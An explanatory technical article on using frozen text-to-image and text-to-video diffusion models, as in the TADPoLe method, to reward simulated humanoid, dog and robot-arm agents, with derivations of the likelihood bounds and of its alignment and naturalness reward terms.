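# Pretrained image and video generators as rewards for agents told what to do in words

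## Why use an image or video generator to reward an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favor actions that lead to more reward. Someone has to supply the rule that determines the reward, and in the standard benchmarks for simulated robots, people wrote that rule by hand.

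Since 2023, researchers have also tried taking the reward from a text-conditioned image or video generator, a model that turns a written description into a picture or clip. The generator receives rendered pictures of the agent and a prompt such as "a person kneeling", and a formula turns its output into a score for how well the pictures match the prompt. The generator was trained on captioned material from the internet and is frozen, meaning its weights don't change while it is used to score the agent. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of this approach called TADPoLe.

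### What it takes to reward kneeling

Suppose someone wants a simulated humanoid to kneel. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a set of benchmark tasks for physical control, includes a humanoid with 21 joints. At each time step, the state of the simulation consists of 54 numbers. The agent observes 67 numbers computed from that state and outputs 21 numbers between −1 and 1, which drive the joints. A physics engine then computes the next state. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to its actions.

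The environment also gives out a reward r at each step, between 0 and 1 in this suite. The sum of the rewards over an attempt, or episode, is the return. During training, later rewards usually count for a little less, through a discount factor γ just below 1:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Learning changes the network's weights to increase the expected return. The reward is the agent's only information about its task, so training doesn't encourage anything the reward leaves out. For the humanoid, Tassa and colleagues supplied rewards for standing, walking and running, with target horizontal speeds of 0, 1 and 10 metres per second respectively, but no reward for kneeling.

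Some idea of what one would involve comes from a file of extra tasks for a flat, two-dimensional stick figure, built on dm_control, the software package behind the suite. Its rewards rest on a helper function that gives 1 while some quantity lies in a wanted range and falls off smoothly outside it. For standing, the torso must be at least 1.15 metres up, and this counts three times as much as keeping the torso vertical. Sitting on the knees needs a formula of its own:

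r = T × L × exp(−(d₁ + d₂)/2)

T is a torso score like the one for standing, but with the height lowered to 0.55 metres. L is a leg score, with targets of below 0.15 metres for the lower legs and below 0.10 metres for the feet, weighted three to one. The distances d₁ and d₂ measure how far each foot is horizontally from its thigh, beyond an allowance of 0.1. A lunge, which is close to kneeling on one knee, has different thresholds: the torso at 0.75 metres, one lower leg near the ground and the other above 0.25 metres, and the front thigh and back shin both horizontal.

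None of these numbers follows from the word "kneeling". Somebody chose them for one body, and they don't carry over to another. The standing reward in ManiSkill, another robot benchmark, uses the height of the head instead of the torso (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*). Tassa and colleagues also warn that it is surprisingly easy to write a task that an agent can solve by an unintended trick. They ran a variety of learning agents against every task in their suite and revised each task until the tricks stopped working. Even a sound reward may leave much of the behavior unspecified. Their humanoid can satisfy its locomotion tasks by running backwards or sideways, which they consider an advantage for studying exploration, but few people would accept that as a response to the instruction "walk".

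Writing reward code by hand is a minor nuisance for one pose, but a real obstacle if you want to cover every pose a person might name. Luo and colleagues start from this problem. They observe that existing algorithms can make a humanoid stand, but that kneeling, doing splits or standing with hands on hips remains difficult because there is no suitable reward. Yet typing "a person kneeling" is quick, and the internet holds plenty of captioned pictures of people doing it. A model trained on those pictures should contain, in some form, the knowledge that the stick-figure code specifies in metres.

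### What a diffusion model learns to do

These generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model learns the narrow task of predicting the random noise added to a picture. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) sets out the training procedure that later image generators build on. One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a picture x from the training set.
2. Pick a noise level at random from 1 to 1,000.
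3. Draw a random value for every entry of the picture from a bell curve. Together these values form the noise ε.
4. Mix the two into a corrupted picture, √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, where the number a shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises.
5. Give the network the corrupted picture and the noise level, and have it predict ε.
6. Measure the squared difference between the prediction and the true ε, and nudge the weights to reduce it.

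The exercise gets harder as the noise level rises. In the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the picture keeps about 95 per cent of its original strength at level 100, about 28 per cent at level 500 and less than 1 per cent at level 1,000. At low levels the network only has to clean up some grain, but near the top so little of the picture is left that the network has to rely on what pictures in general look like. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time.

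A text-conditioned model receives a caption along with the corrupted picture, and during training the developers withhold the caption from some examples. The trained network can therefore make two predictions about the same corrupted picture, a conditional one with the prompt and an unconditional one without it. Suppose the picture shows a person on one knee, with so much noise that only a smudged outline is visible. Without a caption, the network has to guess the original picture from the outline alone. The caption "a person kneeling" narrows the guess, so the two predictions differ.

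Image generators already exploit this difference. As Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, describe the usual recipe, the generator computes

(1 + ω) × conditional prediction − ω × unconditional prediction

and removes the result from the noisy image. A larger ω pushes the image harder towards what the caption adds, at some cost in variety. The two predictions are also the raw material of the TADPoLe reward, which combines an alignment term, meant to measure fit with the prompt, and a naturalness term, meant to measure whether the behaviour looks plausible.

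### A policy as a producer of video

A picture generator is relevant to training a simulated walking robot because the simulator can draw what happens in it. Each action leads to a new state, the simulator renders the state as a frame, and the frames in sequence make a video. In *Text-Aware Diffusion Policies*, a workshop paper that preceded TADPoLe, Luo and Sun (2023) treat agents as "trainable video renderers", since changing the policy changes the video. Training an agent to kneel then becomes an indirect form of text-to-video generation. As they point out, this has the advantage that the video always stays smooth and consistent with the rules of the environment, because the simulator draws it.

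The TADPoLe paper builds its method on the same view. A policy produces frames from actions, and a text-to-image model produces frames from words, so one can ask how likely the model would have been to produce the policy's frame. At each step, the policy selects an action from the current state, the physics engine computes the next state, and the simulator renders it. The program adds noise to the rendered frame and passes it to the frozen generator, which makes one prediction with the text prompt and one without it. A formula combines the two predictions into a single number, which the learning algorithm uses as it would a hand-written reward. The basic version scores each frame separately with a text-to-image model, while Video-TADPoLe scores short runs of frames with a text-to-video model.

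The policy works from the state of the simulation, while the generator gets only the picture and the prompt. The reward uses no speed sensor or joint angle, and the generator never produces a new image.

The idea of using a frozen generator in this way comes from DreamFusion, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Poole and colleagues wanted to make 3D objects from text, but there were no large collections of captioned 3D models to train on. Their method begins with a neural radiance field, a small network that stores the density and colour of every point in a volume, so that a program can compute how the volume looks from any camera position. The network's weights are random at first. The program picks a random camera position, renders the view, adds noise, and has Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model, predict that noise given a caption such as "a DSLR photo of a peacock on a surfboard".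 It uses the difference between the predicted and the true noise to correct the view, and passes this correction back through the renderer to the network's weights. After many repetitions from many angles, the volume contains something that resembles the caption from every side. The method uses no 3D training data and leaves Imagen, which Poole and colleagues describe as an "efficient, frozen critic", unchanged.

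DreamFusion scores images of one solid object from different camera angles, so the object's geometry has to look right from all of them. TADPoLe instead scores images of a humanoid at different moments in time, and physics limits how much the humanoid can change between them. It can't jump from lying down to kneeling between two frames, however well the second frame would score.

The analogy is imperfect because the agent gets less information from the generator than DreamFusion does, which makes its problem harder. DreamFusion's generator returns a correction for every part of the image. Because the renderer is differentiable (small changes in the picture can be traced back to small changes in the weights), that correction can be used to work out which way to adjust the weights. TADPoLe reduces the generator's output to one number per step. A low number indicates that the frame was poor,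 but not which joint to bend. The agent has to learn this by trial and error, across two million steps in the Humanoid and Dog experiments.

DreamFusion also showed early on how judging by pictures alone can fail. Without a safeguard, the optimisation could satisfy the caption by painting a squirrel onto a flat surface, which looks the same as a squirrel from some angles. Poole and colleagues countered this by sometimes rendering the object without its colours, so that only its shape could affect the score. An agent has less room for this trick, because it controls the joints of a fixed body and can't repaint itself, but its reward also depends only on how things look.

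Before Poole and colleagues, Dream Fields had steered a 3D model with a frozen network, CLIP, which is a contrastive vision-language model (one that gives matching pictures and captions similar vectors). Poole and colleagues report that the objects it produced tended to lack realism and accuracy. The TADPoLe paper applies similar reasoning to behaviour. It hypothesises that a model able to produce natural-looking pictures of people has also learned something about how people hold themselves and move, and that some of this will pass into the policy along with the meaning of the prompt. Luo and Sun also saw a scientific interest in the set-up, because if the generator has learned only from still pictures and stays frozen, the agent's success or failure at a movement shows how much a model can learn about movement from stills.

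### What "without demonstrations" can mean

An older alternative to hand-written rewards is to show the agent what to do with a demonstration, which is a recording of a person, a robot or a scripted controller doing the task. The appeal of a generator trained on the internet is that it might make such recordings unnecessary, and papers in this area often advertise that their agents learn "without demonstrations". That description covers cases that differ a good deal in how much help the agent gets. It therefore helps to have a broader term, in-domain data, for any pictures or videos from the environment in which the agent trains.

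In the strictest case, as with TADPoLe, researchers use no in-domain data. The user supplies a prompt, and the generator has had no training on that environment. This condition rules out only recordings, so other information can still get in. Luo and colleagues set the relative weights of the two reward terms based on how well the humanoid then stood and walked, as measured by the benchmark's hand-written (ground-truth) reward. They kept those weights for the other tasks, so the leak is small, but someone starting on a new body with no ground-truth reward could not repeat that step.

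A slightly looser condition allows still images of the agent. *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the image part of a video generator on 20 still pictures from each environment, captioned with a rare made-up word for the agent's body. It left the part that handles motion unchanged, so the fine-tuning taught the generator what a particular robot arm looks like but not how that arm opens a drawer.

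A generator can also be adapted using videos of other tasks. For the robot-arm experiments in the same 2025 study, the researchers collected 25 expert videos for each of seven tasks and tested the adapted generators on nine tasks, seven of them new. The agent learns the new tasks without demonstrations of them, but someone still had to produce 175 recordings of competent behaviour in that environment. Overlap between the videos and the test tasks is also easy to miss. Two of the nine test tasks, closing a door and pushing a coffee mug, were in the videos. The humanoid and dog recordings showed walking, which was also the task on which the study reported numbers. Only prompts such as "a dog jumping" described something the recordings did not contain.

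In the most task-specific approach, the generator learns from expert videos of the task it will reward. Two earlier systems, VIPER and Diffusion Reward, do this. VIPER trains a video model on expert recordings, then rewards the agent for producing frames to which the model assigns high probability. Diffusion Reward does something similar with a diffusion model. Expert videos are the most relevant training data possible, but recording them requires someone who can already do the task in that environment, so none exist for a humanoid that has never knelt.

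*GenRL* (2024) connects a video-language model to a learned simulation of the agent's environment. It describes its handling of new tasks as "data-free", meaning that a new task requires no additional data. The system still learns from visual data beforehand.

### The test beds

Most of the evidence on these rewards comes from two collections of simulated tasks, and TADPoLe trains its agents on both with an algorithm called TD-MPC. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced the algorithm, which learns a compact model of the environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. Agents trained with TD-MPC had already learned humanoid and dog locomotion from hand-written rewards, so when an agent fails with a generator's reward, the reward is a more likely cause than the learning algorithm.

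The humanoid and the dog both belong to the DeepMind Control Suite. The dog has 223 observed values and 38 action values, the most of any of the 39 Control Suite tasks in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026). Luo and colleagues shortened the episodes from 1,000 steps to 300, which they considered long enough to show that an agent had learned a behaviour. Since a step earns at most 1, the highest possible return falls from 1,000 to 300, so their returns can't be compared directly with those in papers that use full-length episodes. A better comparison is with TD-MPC trained on the ground-truth reward in the shortened episodes, which achieves about 288 for the standing humanoid, 275 for the walking humanoid and 280 for the walking dog.

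Luo and colleagues also gave the agent the same starting pose every time, whereas Tassa and colleagues had varied it to prevent an agent from memorising one fixed sequence of movements. Luo and colleagues explain that they wanted to study whether the agent follows the prompt, not how robust it is. That is reasonable, but an agent that learns to kneel in their set-up has learned to do so from only one starting pose. Finally, they recoloured the terrain as green grass under a blue sky, which probably helps by making the frames look more like the photographs on which the generator was trained.

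The other collection is *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), which simulates a Sawyer robot arm at a table. It has 50 tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The agent controls the arm with four numbers per step, three for moving the hand and one for the grip. Each task has its own hand-written reward, which has a maximum of 10 and combines terms for reaching, grasping and placing. Yu and colleagues designed these rewards to make sure that existing algorithms could learn each task individually. The TADPoLe experiments use 12 of the tasks, with simple prompts such as "opening a door", and replace the hand-written reward with the generator's score. The frames in these experiments keep their synthetic look, which is quite unlike the pictures the generator learned from.

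On Meta-World, however, Luo and colleagues supplement the prompt with a sparse success signal, a reward that arrives only when the benchmark registers the task as complete. They follow the design of Diffusion Reward and double the signal's size. The agent still has no demonstration to copy, but it does get a reliable sign that it has finished, which a kneeling humanoid never gets. A success rate on Meta-World therefore reflects both the generator's score and this signal.

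Both collections are still in use, and *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* takes 89 of its 103 tasks from them. Comparing Meta-World results across papers requires some caution, though. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that the benchmark had changed many times since its release without documentation, which prevented a fair comparison of algorithms. They published a new version that can reproduce the older results.

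## How can a model built to make images judge one?

TADPoLe calculates its reward from a diffusion model's two predictions of the noise in a frame, one made with the prompt and one without it. This works only if the size of the model's errors carries information about how probable the frame is and how much more probable the prompt makes it.

### From noise to probability

A network trained on a single picture could find the exact noise in a corrupted copy by subtracting the picture. A network trained on millions of pictures has to work out from the corrupted copy what the original looked like. It does this well when the original resembles much of its training data, but it mistakes some of the content of an unusual picture for noise, which increases its error. A small error therefore suggests that the picture is probable.

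Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, set out the link as a bound:

−log p(x) ≤ ½ ∫ w(λ) · E‖ε̂ − ε‖² dλ + c, with w(λ) = 1

Here p(x) is the probability density that the model assigns to the picture x, and its logarithm is the log-likelihood. The added noise is ε, the network's prediction of it is ε̂, and ‖ε̂ − ε‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them over all entries of the picture. E is the average over many random draws of noise. The variable λ measures how much picture is left relative to noise. In the earlier notation, it is log(a/(1−a)). In Ho and colleagues' schedule, it falls from about 2 at noise level 100 to about −2.5 at level 500. The integral adds up the errors over all noise levels, w(λ) sets how much each level counts, and c is a constant that does not depend on the network's weights.

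The right-hand side is an upper bound on −log p(x), so a low total error guarantees a certain minimum likelihood. This holds when all values of λ are weighted equally, but developers usually train with other weightings because the generated pictures look better. Kingma and Gao prove that if the weight never falls as the noise increases, the weighted error is still a bound, though on the likelihood of noisy copies of the picture. Many popular weightings don't meet that condition, and the error at a single noise level covers only one point of the integral.

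TADPoLe uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available text-to-image model, as its judge. Stable Diffusion compresses a picture and then adds noise to the compressed version. The bound also applies here, with x as the compressed picture.

### Choosing a caption for a picture

If the network also receives a caption y, the same calculation gives a bound on −log p(x | y), where p(x | y) is the probability of the picture x given the caption. In 2023 two research groups used this bound to turn image generators into classifiers without further training.

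*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Diffusion Classifier. To identify the breed of a dog in a photograph, the program uses one prompt per breed. It adds noise to the photograph and has the generator predict that noise once with each prompt. It repeats this with new noise at other noise levels, then chooses the prompt with the lowest average error. By Bayes' rule, if all breeds are equally likely beforehand, the prompt that makes the photograph most probable is also the most probable prompt.

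The method depends on using the same noise for every prompt, which removes most of the randomness from the comparison. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, Li and colleagues found that the error varied widely from one draw of noise to the next, while the difference in error between the prompts "Samoyed" and "Great Pyrenees" varied much less.

With Stable Diffusion 2.0, the classifier correctly identified 87.3 per cent of the animals in a set of 37 cat and dog breeds, and 61.4 per cent of pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. A small version of CLIP, the contrastive model, reached 85.4 and 58.2 per cent, and a large open version reached 94.6 and 76.8. These are good results for a model that was not trained to classify images, but the method was slow. On one graphics card, a pet photograph took 18 seconds and an ImageNet picture took about 1,000. With a single noise level on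 the pets, accuracy peaked at around level 500, where much of the picture is gone but its layout remains. Over many draws, spreading the noise levels evenly worked better than staying near the middle.

Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, ran a similar procedure on 13 datasets with Imagen and an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. They gave low noise levels more weight and dropped unlikely labels early to save time. On ImageNet, Imagen scored 62.7 per cent and Stable Diffusion 61.9. CLIP scored 63.4 per cent on pictures as small as those given to Imagen, and 75.1 on larger ones.

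Two other results from Clark and Jaini bear on rendered robots. One test set consists of pictures with misleading surfaces, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Imagen identified the shape correctly in 84.4 per cent of them, Stable Diffusion in 72.5 per cent and CLIP in 51.6 per cent. This is encouraging because a simulated humanoid has a person's outline but not a person's skin or clothes. However, shrinking ImageNet pictures to 64 by 64 pixels reduced Stable Diffusion's accuracy on them from 61.9 to 34.6 per cent, and shrinking them to 32 by 32 reduced it to 15.5 per cent.

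### The easiest picture wins

A classifier compares several prompts for one picture, whereas a reward has to rank the many frames an agent produces for one prompt. The obvious approach is to reward the frame with the lowest error given the prompt.

Krojer, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2023) tested this on photographs in *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* and found that it fails. Given a caption and ten similar photographs, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had to find the one that the caption described. Choosing the photograph with the lowest error was right 11.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. On pairs of pictures that differed only in the verb, such as a person standing at a window and a person sitting at one, it scored 50.6 per cent, again no better than random guessing. The error depended almost entirely on the picture. Some photographs are easier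 to clean up than others, so the method chose the easiest one regardless of the caption.

The images to which a model assigns high likelihood tend to be plain. Pictures of grassy meadows are common, but the blades can be arranged in so many ways that any particular picture has a tiny probability. A blank wall can vary in far fewer ways. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood and found blurry images and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. It also found that images with higher likelihood tended to compress to smaller files.

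An agent with such a reward could score well by keeping the frame as empty as possible, for instance by collapsing out of view. VIPER does reward likelihood directly, but it uses a video model trained on expert recordings.

### Subtracting the difficulty

The remedy is to measure how much the prompt helps. Whatever makes a picture hard to denoise is there with or without the prompt, so subtracting one error from the other should remove much of it. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, give the corresponding formula:

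log p(x | y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ (E‖ε̂(x) − ε‖² − E‖ε̂(x, y) − ε‖²) dλ

Here ε̂(x) is the unconditional prediction and ε̂(x, y) is the conditional one. The left-hand side is the pointwise mutual information between the picture and the caption. It equals log 10, or about 2.3, if the caption makes the picture ten times as probable, zero if the caption makes no difference, and a negative number if the caption makes the picture less probable.

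Pointwise mutual information suits a reward because it ranks frames by p(y | x), the probability of the prompt y given the frame x. By Bayes' rule, it equals log p(y | x) − log p(y), and log p(y) is constant because the prompt doesn't change while the agent trains.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. One frame shows a humanoid kneeling in tall grass, and the other shows it standing against an empty sky. Each entry is an average error over many draws of noise.

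| | No prompt | "a person kneeling" | "a person standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling frame | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.123 |
| Standing frame | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.074 |

The classifier compares errors along each row, and it is right both times because each frame has its lowest error with the prompt that describes it. The agent's reward depends on comparing errors down each column, where the standing frame has the lower error for both prompts because the sky is easy to denoise. Subtracting each error from the same frame's error without a prompt fixes this, giving the correct frame the higher score for each prompt. For "a person kneeling", the kneeling frame scores 0.120 − 0.108 = 0.012 and the standing frame scores 0.080 − 0.082 = −0.002. For "a person standing", the kneeling frame scores −0.003 and the standing frame scores 0.006.

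When Krojer and colleagues subtracted the error without text on real photographs, accuracy rose from 11.1 to 61.5 per cent on the ten-photograph task and from 50.6 to 77.3 per cent on pairs that differed in the verb. A large open version of CLIP still did better, with 79.9 and 85.6 per cent. Krojer and colleagues averaged over 250 draws of noise for each picture and caption, and with only 10 draws their accuracy on the ten-photograph task dropped to 46.1 per cent. TADPoLe draws noise once per frame, so any single reward is likely to be much less reliable than these accuracies suggest, although an agent sees a great many rewards.

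The equation is exact only for the best possible denoiser. A real network makes additional errors both with and without the prompt, and the subtraction gives them opposite signs, so the result may be too high or too low. Kong and colleagues say they can't guarantee an upper or a lower bound. Anyone who uses the result therefore has to treat it as an estimate and test how good it is.

### The gap between the two predictions

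There is another way to combine the predictions, which ignores the true noise and measures how far apart they are. Expanding the squares shows how this squared gap relates to the difference in errors:

‖ε̂(x) − ε‖² − ‖ε̂(x, y) − ε‖² = ‖ε̂(x, y) − ε̂(x)‖² + 2 (ε − ε̂(x, y)) · (ε̂(x, y) − ε̂(x))

For the best possible denoiser, the last term averages to zero over pictures paired with their proper captions, so the squared gap and the difference in errors average to the same mutual information. They can disagree for a single picture. In the example above, the prompt "a person standing" made the prediction for the kneeling frame worse, so the difference in errors was negative, but the squared gap would still be positive. The equality also isn't guaranteed when the prompt doesn't describe the picture, and an untrained agent mostly produces such pictures. TADPoLe uses the squared gap as its alignment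 term and the difference in errors as its naturalness term.

Kong and colleagues generally preferred the squared gap because it varies less from one draw of noise to another. They tested it on ARO, a benchmark in which a model has to tell a caption from versions with the words rearranged. On captions about relations between objects, such as who is riding what, accuracy was 69.1 per cent with the gap, 50.0 per cent (chance) with the conditional error alone, and 51.4 per cent with the version of CLIP that has the same text encoder. The gap was more accurate than CLIP on "sitting on" (78.9 per cent against 49.7) but less accurate on "beneath" (50 per cent against 90).

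The gap is also what image generators use to follow a prompt. The formula quoted earlier from DreamFusion, which adds ω times the gap to the conditional prediction, is called classifier-free guidance. Before it, developers steered a diffusion model with a separate classifier that they had to train on noisy pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed that the generator's own two predictions can take the classifier's place. If both predictions are exact, then

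ε̂(x, y) − ε̂(x) = −√(1−a) · ∇ log p(y | noisy picture)

∇ is the gradient, a list with one number for each entry of the picture. Together these numbers give the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise the log-probability of the text fastest. The minus sign is there because the generator removes the predicted noise, so subtracting the gap moves the picture towards the caption.

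This gives the size of the gap a second meaning, which fits poorly with its use as a score. The length of a gradient measures how steeply a quantity is rising, not how high it already is. A noisy frame might therefore have a large gap because it fits the prompt, or because a modest edit would make it fit much better. Ho and Salimans also warn that there may be no classifier whose gradient matches the gap, since a neural network's predictions need not be the gradient of any function.

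### Counting, position and unfamiliar pictures

The 2023 studies included few tests of whether a generator understands how the parts of a scene fit together, and the early results were mixed. Li and colleagues used Winoground, in which a model must match two captions, made of the same words in different orders, to their pictures. Stable Diffusion got 38.5 per cent of the examples right, compared with 33.0 per cent for a large CLIP model and 89.5 per cent for people. Clark and Jaini rendered simple scenes with two coloured shapes and found that Stable Diffusion could often match a colour to a shape but could not do tasks involving position, such as telling which object was on the right.

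*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion much more broadly, on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The generators were clearly weak at counting, and CLIP usually recognised objects better than they did. But the newest of the three, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, beat every other model on position, including the CLIP models.

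Later work on generation suggests that familiarity matters here. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) compares combinations included in a model's training data with combinations held out of it. Spatial relations were reliable in the familiar combinations but deteriorated most in the new ones. Counting deteriorated less, and attributes such as colour least. "Kneeling" is common in captioned photographs, whereas a prompt that puts a limb in an unusual place requires the kind of new spatial arrangement on which these models did worst. A model may still be better at recognising such an arrangement than at drawing it.

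An unfamiliar visual style can also make a generator a worse judge, which is a bigger concern when the pictures come from a simulator. Jeong and colleagues had each generator make pictures, kept the ones that human checkers approved, and then tested every generator on its own pictures and on the others'. All of them did worse on pictures that another generator had made. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had the largest drop, 33 to 40 percentage points on tasks about colour and position. A rendered robot arm surely looks even less like a generator's own pictures than these polished synthetic images did.

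Better generators aren't necessarily better judges, either. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium draws complicated scenes better than earlier versions, but it averaged 39 per cent across the ten benchmarks, against 43 for those versions. Krojer and colleagues had already seen this with Stable Diffusion XL, which scored below version 2.1 on nearly everything.

The noise level is part of the trouble. When Stable Diffusion 3 Medium judged pictures made by version 2.0, accuracy was zero at more than half of the noise levels. With very little noise, the prompt made little difference to the prediction, and with a lot, the prompt overwrote the picture. Only the levels in between kept the picture recognisable and let the prompt affect the prediction. Jeong and colleagues used 5 per cent of each benchmark's labelled examples to learn which levels to trust, and another 5 per cent to check the choice. On a test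 of matching attributes to simple shapes, accuracy rose from 63 to 98 per cent. To use this method for an agent learning a new behaviour, someone would first have to collect labelled frames.

### A generator that scores its own pictures

These studies only ask a generator to choose among existing pictures. A reward faces a harder test, because training actively searches for whatever scores well. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, put the contrast between the two errors through that test. They used it to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with reinforcement learning. Their reward is a log-ratio:

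D = log(error without the prompt) − log(error with the prompt)

Unlike subtraction, a ratio removes any difficulty that multiplies both errors equally. In the invented example, subtraction gave the kneeling frame a score of 0.012 for its own prompt, twice the standing frame's 0.006, partly because all the kneeling frame's errors were larger. The log-ratios are much closer, at 0.105 and 0.078.

For each prompt, the generator makes 16 pictures, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward therefore has to rank pictures made for the same prompt, just as an agent's reward has to rank frames. Before training anything, Lee and colleagues tested how well different scores ranked pictures. They used pairs made for the same prompt in which one picture was more correct than the other, according to an object detector or a text reader. The log-ratio was higher for the more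 correct picture in 60 per cent of pairs on prompts about objects and their arrangement, and in 63 per cent on prompts asking for written words. The conditional error alone ranked the pair correctly in 48 and 51 per cent. It mostly measured how plain a picture was, with a correlation of −0.75 between the generator's confidence and the size of the compressed image file.

Sixty per cent is a weak signal, but over 2,000 rounds of training it improved the generator. The score for rendering text correctly rose from 0.626 to 0.704, and ImageReward, a measure of human preference, rose from 0.91 to 1.09. The score on GenEval, a benchmark for placing the right objects in the right arrangement, rose only slightly, from 0.687 to 0.706. Stronger classifier-free guidance scored nearly as high on GenEval (0.690), but it raised the text score only to 0.644.

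In a comparison run, the researchers kept the recipe but rewarded low conditional error instead, and the generator got worse on every measure. Its GenEval score fell to 0.474 and its text score to 0.446. Because this reward favors easy pictures, training taught the generator to make them. Its pictures became visibly simpler, with image files averaging 213 kibibytes instead of 334.

Unlike TADPoLe, which uses a separate frozen model, CANDOR scores pictures with the current weights of the generator being trained. That opens a loophole, because the generator could raise D by getting worse at predicting noise without the prompt. Lee and colleagues checked for this by running the trained generator on a fixed set of older pictures, and found that its predictions without the prompt had become slightly better. An agent rewarded by a frozen generator can't use that loophole, since nothing it does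 changes the generator's weights. But CANDOR has the advantage of scoring the generator's own pictures rather than frames from a simulator.

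## What do the alignment and naturalness terms measure?

Luo and colleagues justify TADPoLe's alignment and naturalness terms separately. The alignment term is the squared gap between the generator's two predictions, and the naturalness term is the difference between those predictions' errors. Both are computed from the same three lists of numbers, so algebra can show to what extent each justification is correct.

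### One reward, step by step

Suppose the agent is a humanoid and the prompt is "a person kneeling". The program arrives at one reward as follows.

1. The simulator renders the humanoid's new state as a frame.
2. Stable Diffusion compresses the frame.
3. The program draws fresh noise, e, and mixes it into the compressed frame. For poses, the noise level lies between 400 and 500.
4. The network predicts the noise without the prompt. This is the unconditional prediction, u.
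5. From the same noisy frame, it predicts the noise again with the prompt. This is the conditional prediction, c.
6. The program computes the two terms:

alignment = |c − u|²

naturalness = |u − e|² − |c − e|²

7. It multiplies the alignment term by 2,000 and the naturalness term by 200, applies a function called symlog to each product, and adds the results.

As in the earlier formulas, |c − u|² is the sum of squared differences over all entries. Luo and colleagues also call the alignment term a mean squared error, which is this sum divided by the number of entries. Dividing by that constant affects the choice of weights but not what the terms measure. Symlog compresses large values by replacing a positive x with ln(1 + x) and a negative x with −ln(1 + |x|).

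We can picture e, u and c as three points in space. The alignment term is the squared distance between c and u, so it does not depend on e. The naturalness term is positive if c is closer to e than u is, and negative if c is further away.

The prompt changes the prediction only slightly. With a weight of 2,000, the alignment term alone gives a reward of 1 when the mean squared gap is about 0.0009. At that gap, a typical entry of c differs from the same entry of u by about 0.03, while a typical noise entry has a size of about 1.

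### Why the authors chose these terms

Luo and colleagues hypothesize that the alignment term works as follows at a suitable noise level. Without a prompt, the network only has to turn the noisy frame into some clean picture, so they expect it to make small changes that lead to the nearest plausible one. With the prompt "a person kneeling", they expect the network to do "extra work" if the noisy frame contains features that fit the prompt, moving the frame towards that kind of picture and putting c far from u. If the frame has no such features, they expect the prompt to change the result little, so c stays near u.

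Luo and colleagues justify the naturalness term by how well the network can reconstruct a frame. If the network predicts the added noise exactly, subtracting the prediction gives back the original frame. They take this as a sign that the frame looks natural by the standards of the generator's training pictures, so they want |c − e|² to be small. They also want c to be closer to e than u is, because this would confirm that the prompt helped, so the formula subtracts one error from the other.

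### Two noises, almost the same reward

In an example with only two entries per list, u = (0, 0) and c = (0.02, 0), so the prompt moves the prediction by 0.02 in one direction. The alignment term is 0.02² = 0.0004, which becomes 0.8 after weighting and then ln 1.8 = 0.588 after symlog.

Now suppose the true noise is e = (0.02, 0), so the prompt has moved the prediction exactly onto it. The naturalness term is 0.0004 − 0 = 0.0004, which becomes 0.08 after weighting and 0.077 after symlog. The reward is 0.588 + 0.077, or about 0.66.

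Suppose instead that e = (0, 0), so the unconditional prediction was already perfect and adding the prompt made it worse. The naturalness term is then 0 − 0.0004, which ends up as −0.077, and the reward is about 0.51.

The agent therefore receives about three quarters as much reward when the prompt makes the network's prediction worse as when it makes the prediction exactly right. A frame where the prompt doesn't change the prediction (c = u) receives 0. In this example, the reward reaches zero only at e = (−0.09, 0), where the true noise is on the opposite side of u from c and 4.5 times as far from u.

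Real noise has much larger entries than these, but the rewards depend only on the differences between e, u and c. Adding the same numbers to all three lists would leave both rewards unchanged.

### The naturalness term subtracts the alignment term

The example follows a general rule. Write d for the gap c − u, so that the alignment term is |d|². Then c − e = d + (u − e), and expanding the square gives

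naturalness = 2 d · (e − u) − |d|²

The dot product d · (e − u) is positive if the prompt moved the prediction towards the true noise, and negative if it moved the prediction away. From twice this quantity, the naturalness term subtracts |d|², exactly what the alignment term rewards. Adding the two terms with equal weights would cancel the gap altogether and leave 2 d · (e − u). With the weights that Luo and colleagues use, and leaving out symlog, the sum is

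2,000 × alignment + 200 × naturalness = 1,800 |d|² + 400 d · (e − u)

The part with |d|² rewards any effect of the prompt, right or wrong, and the other part rewards an effect in the right direction.

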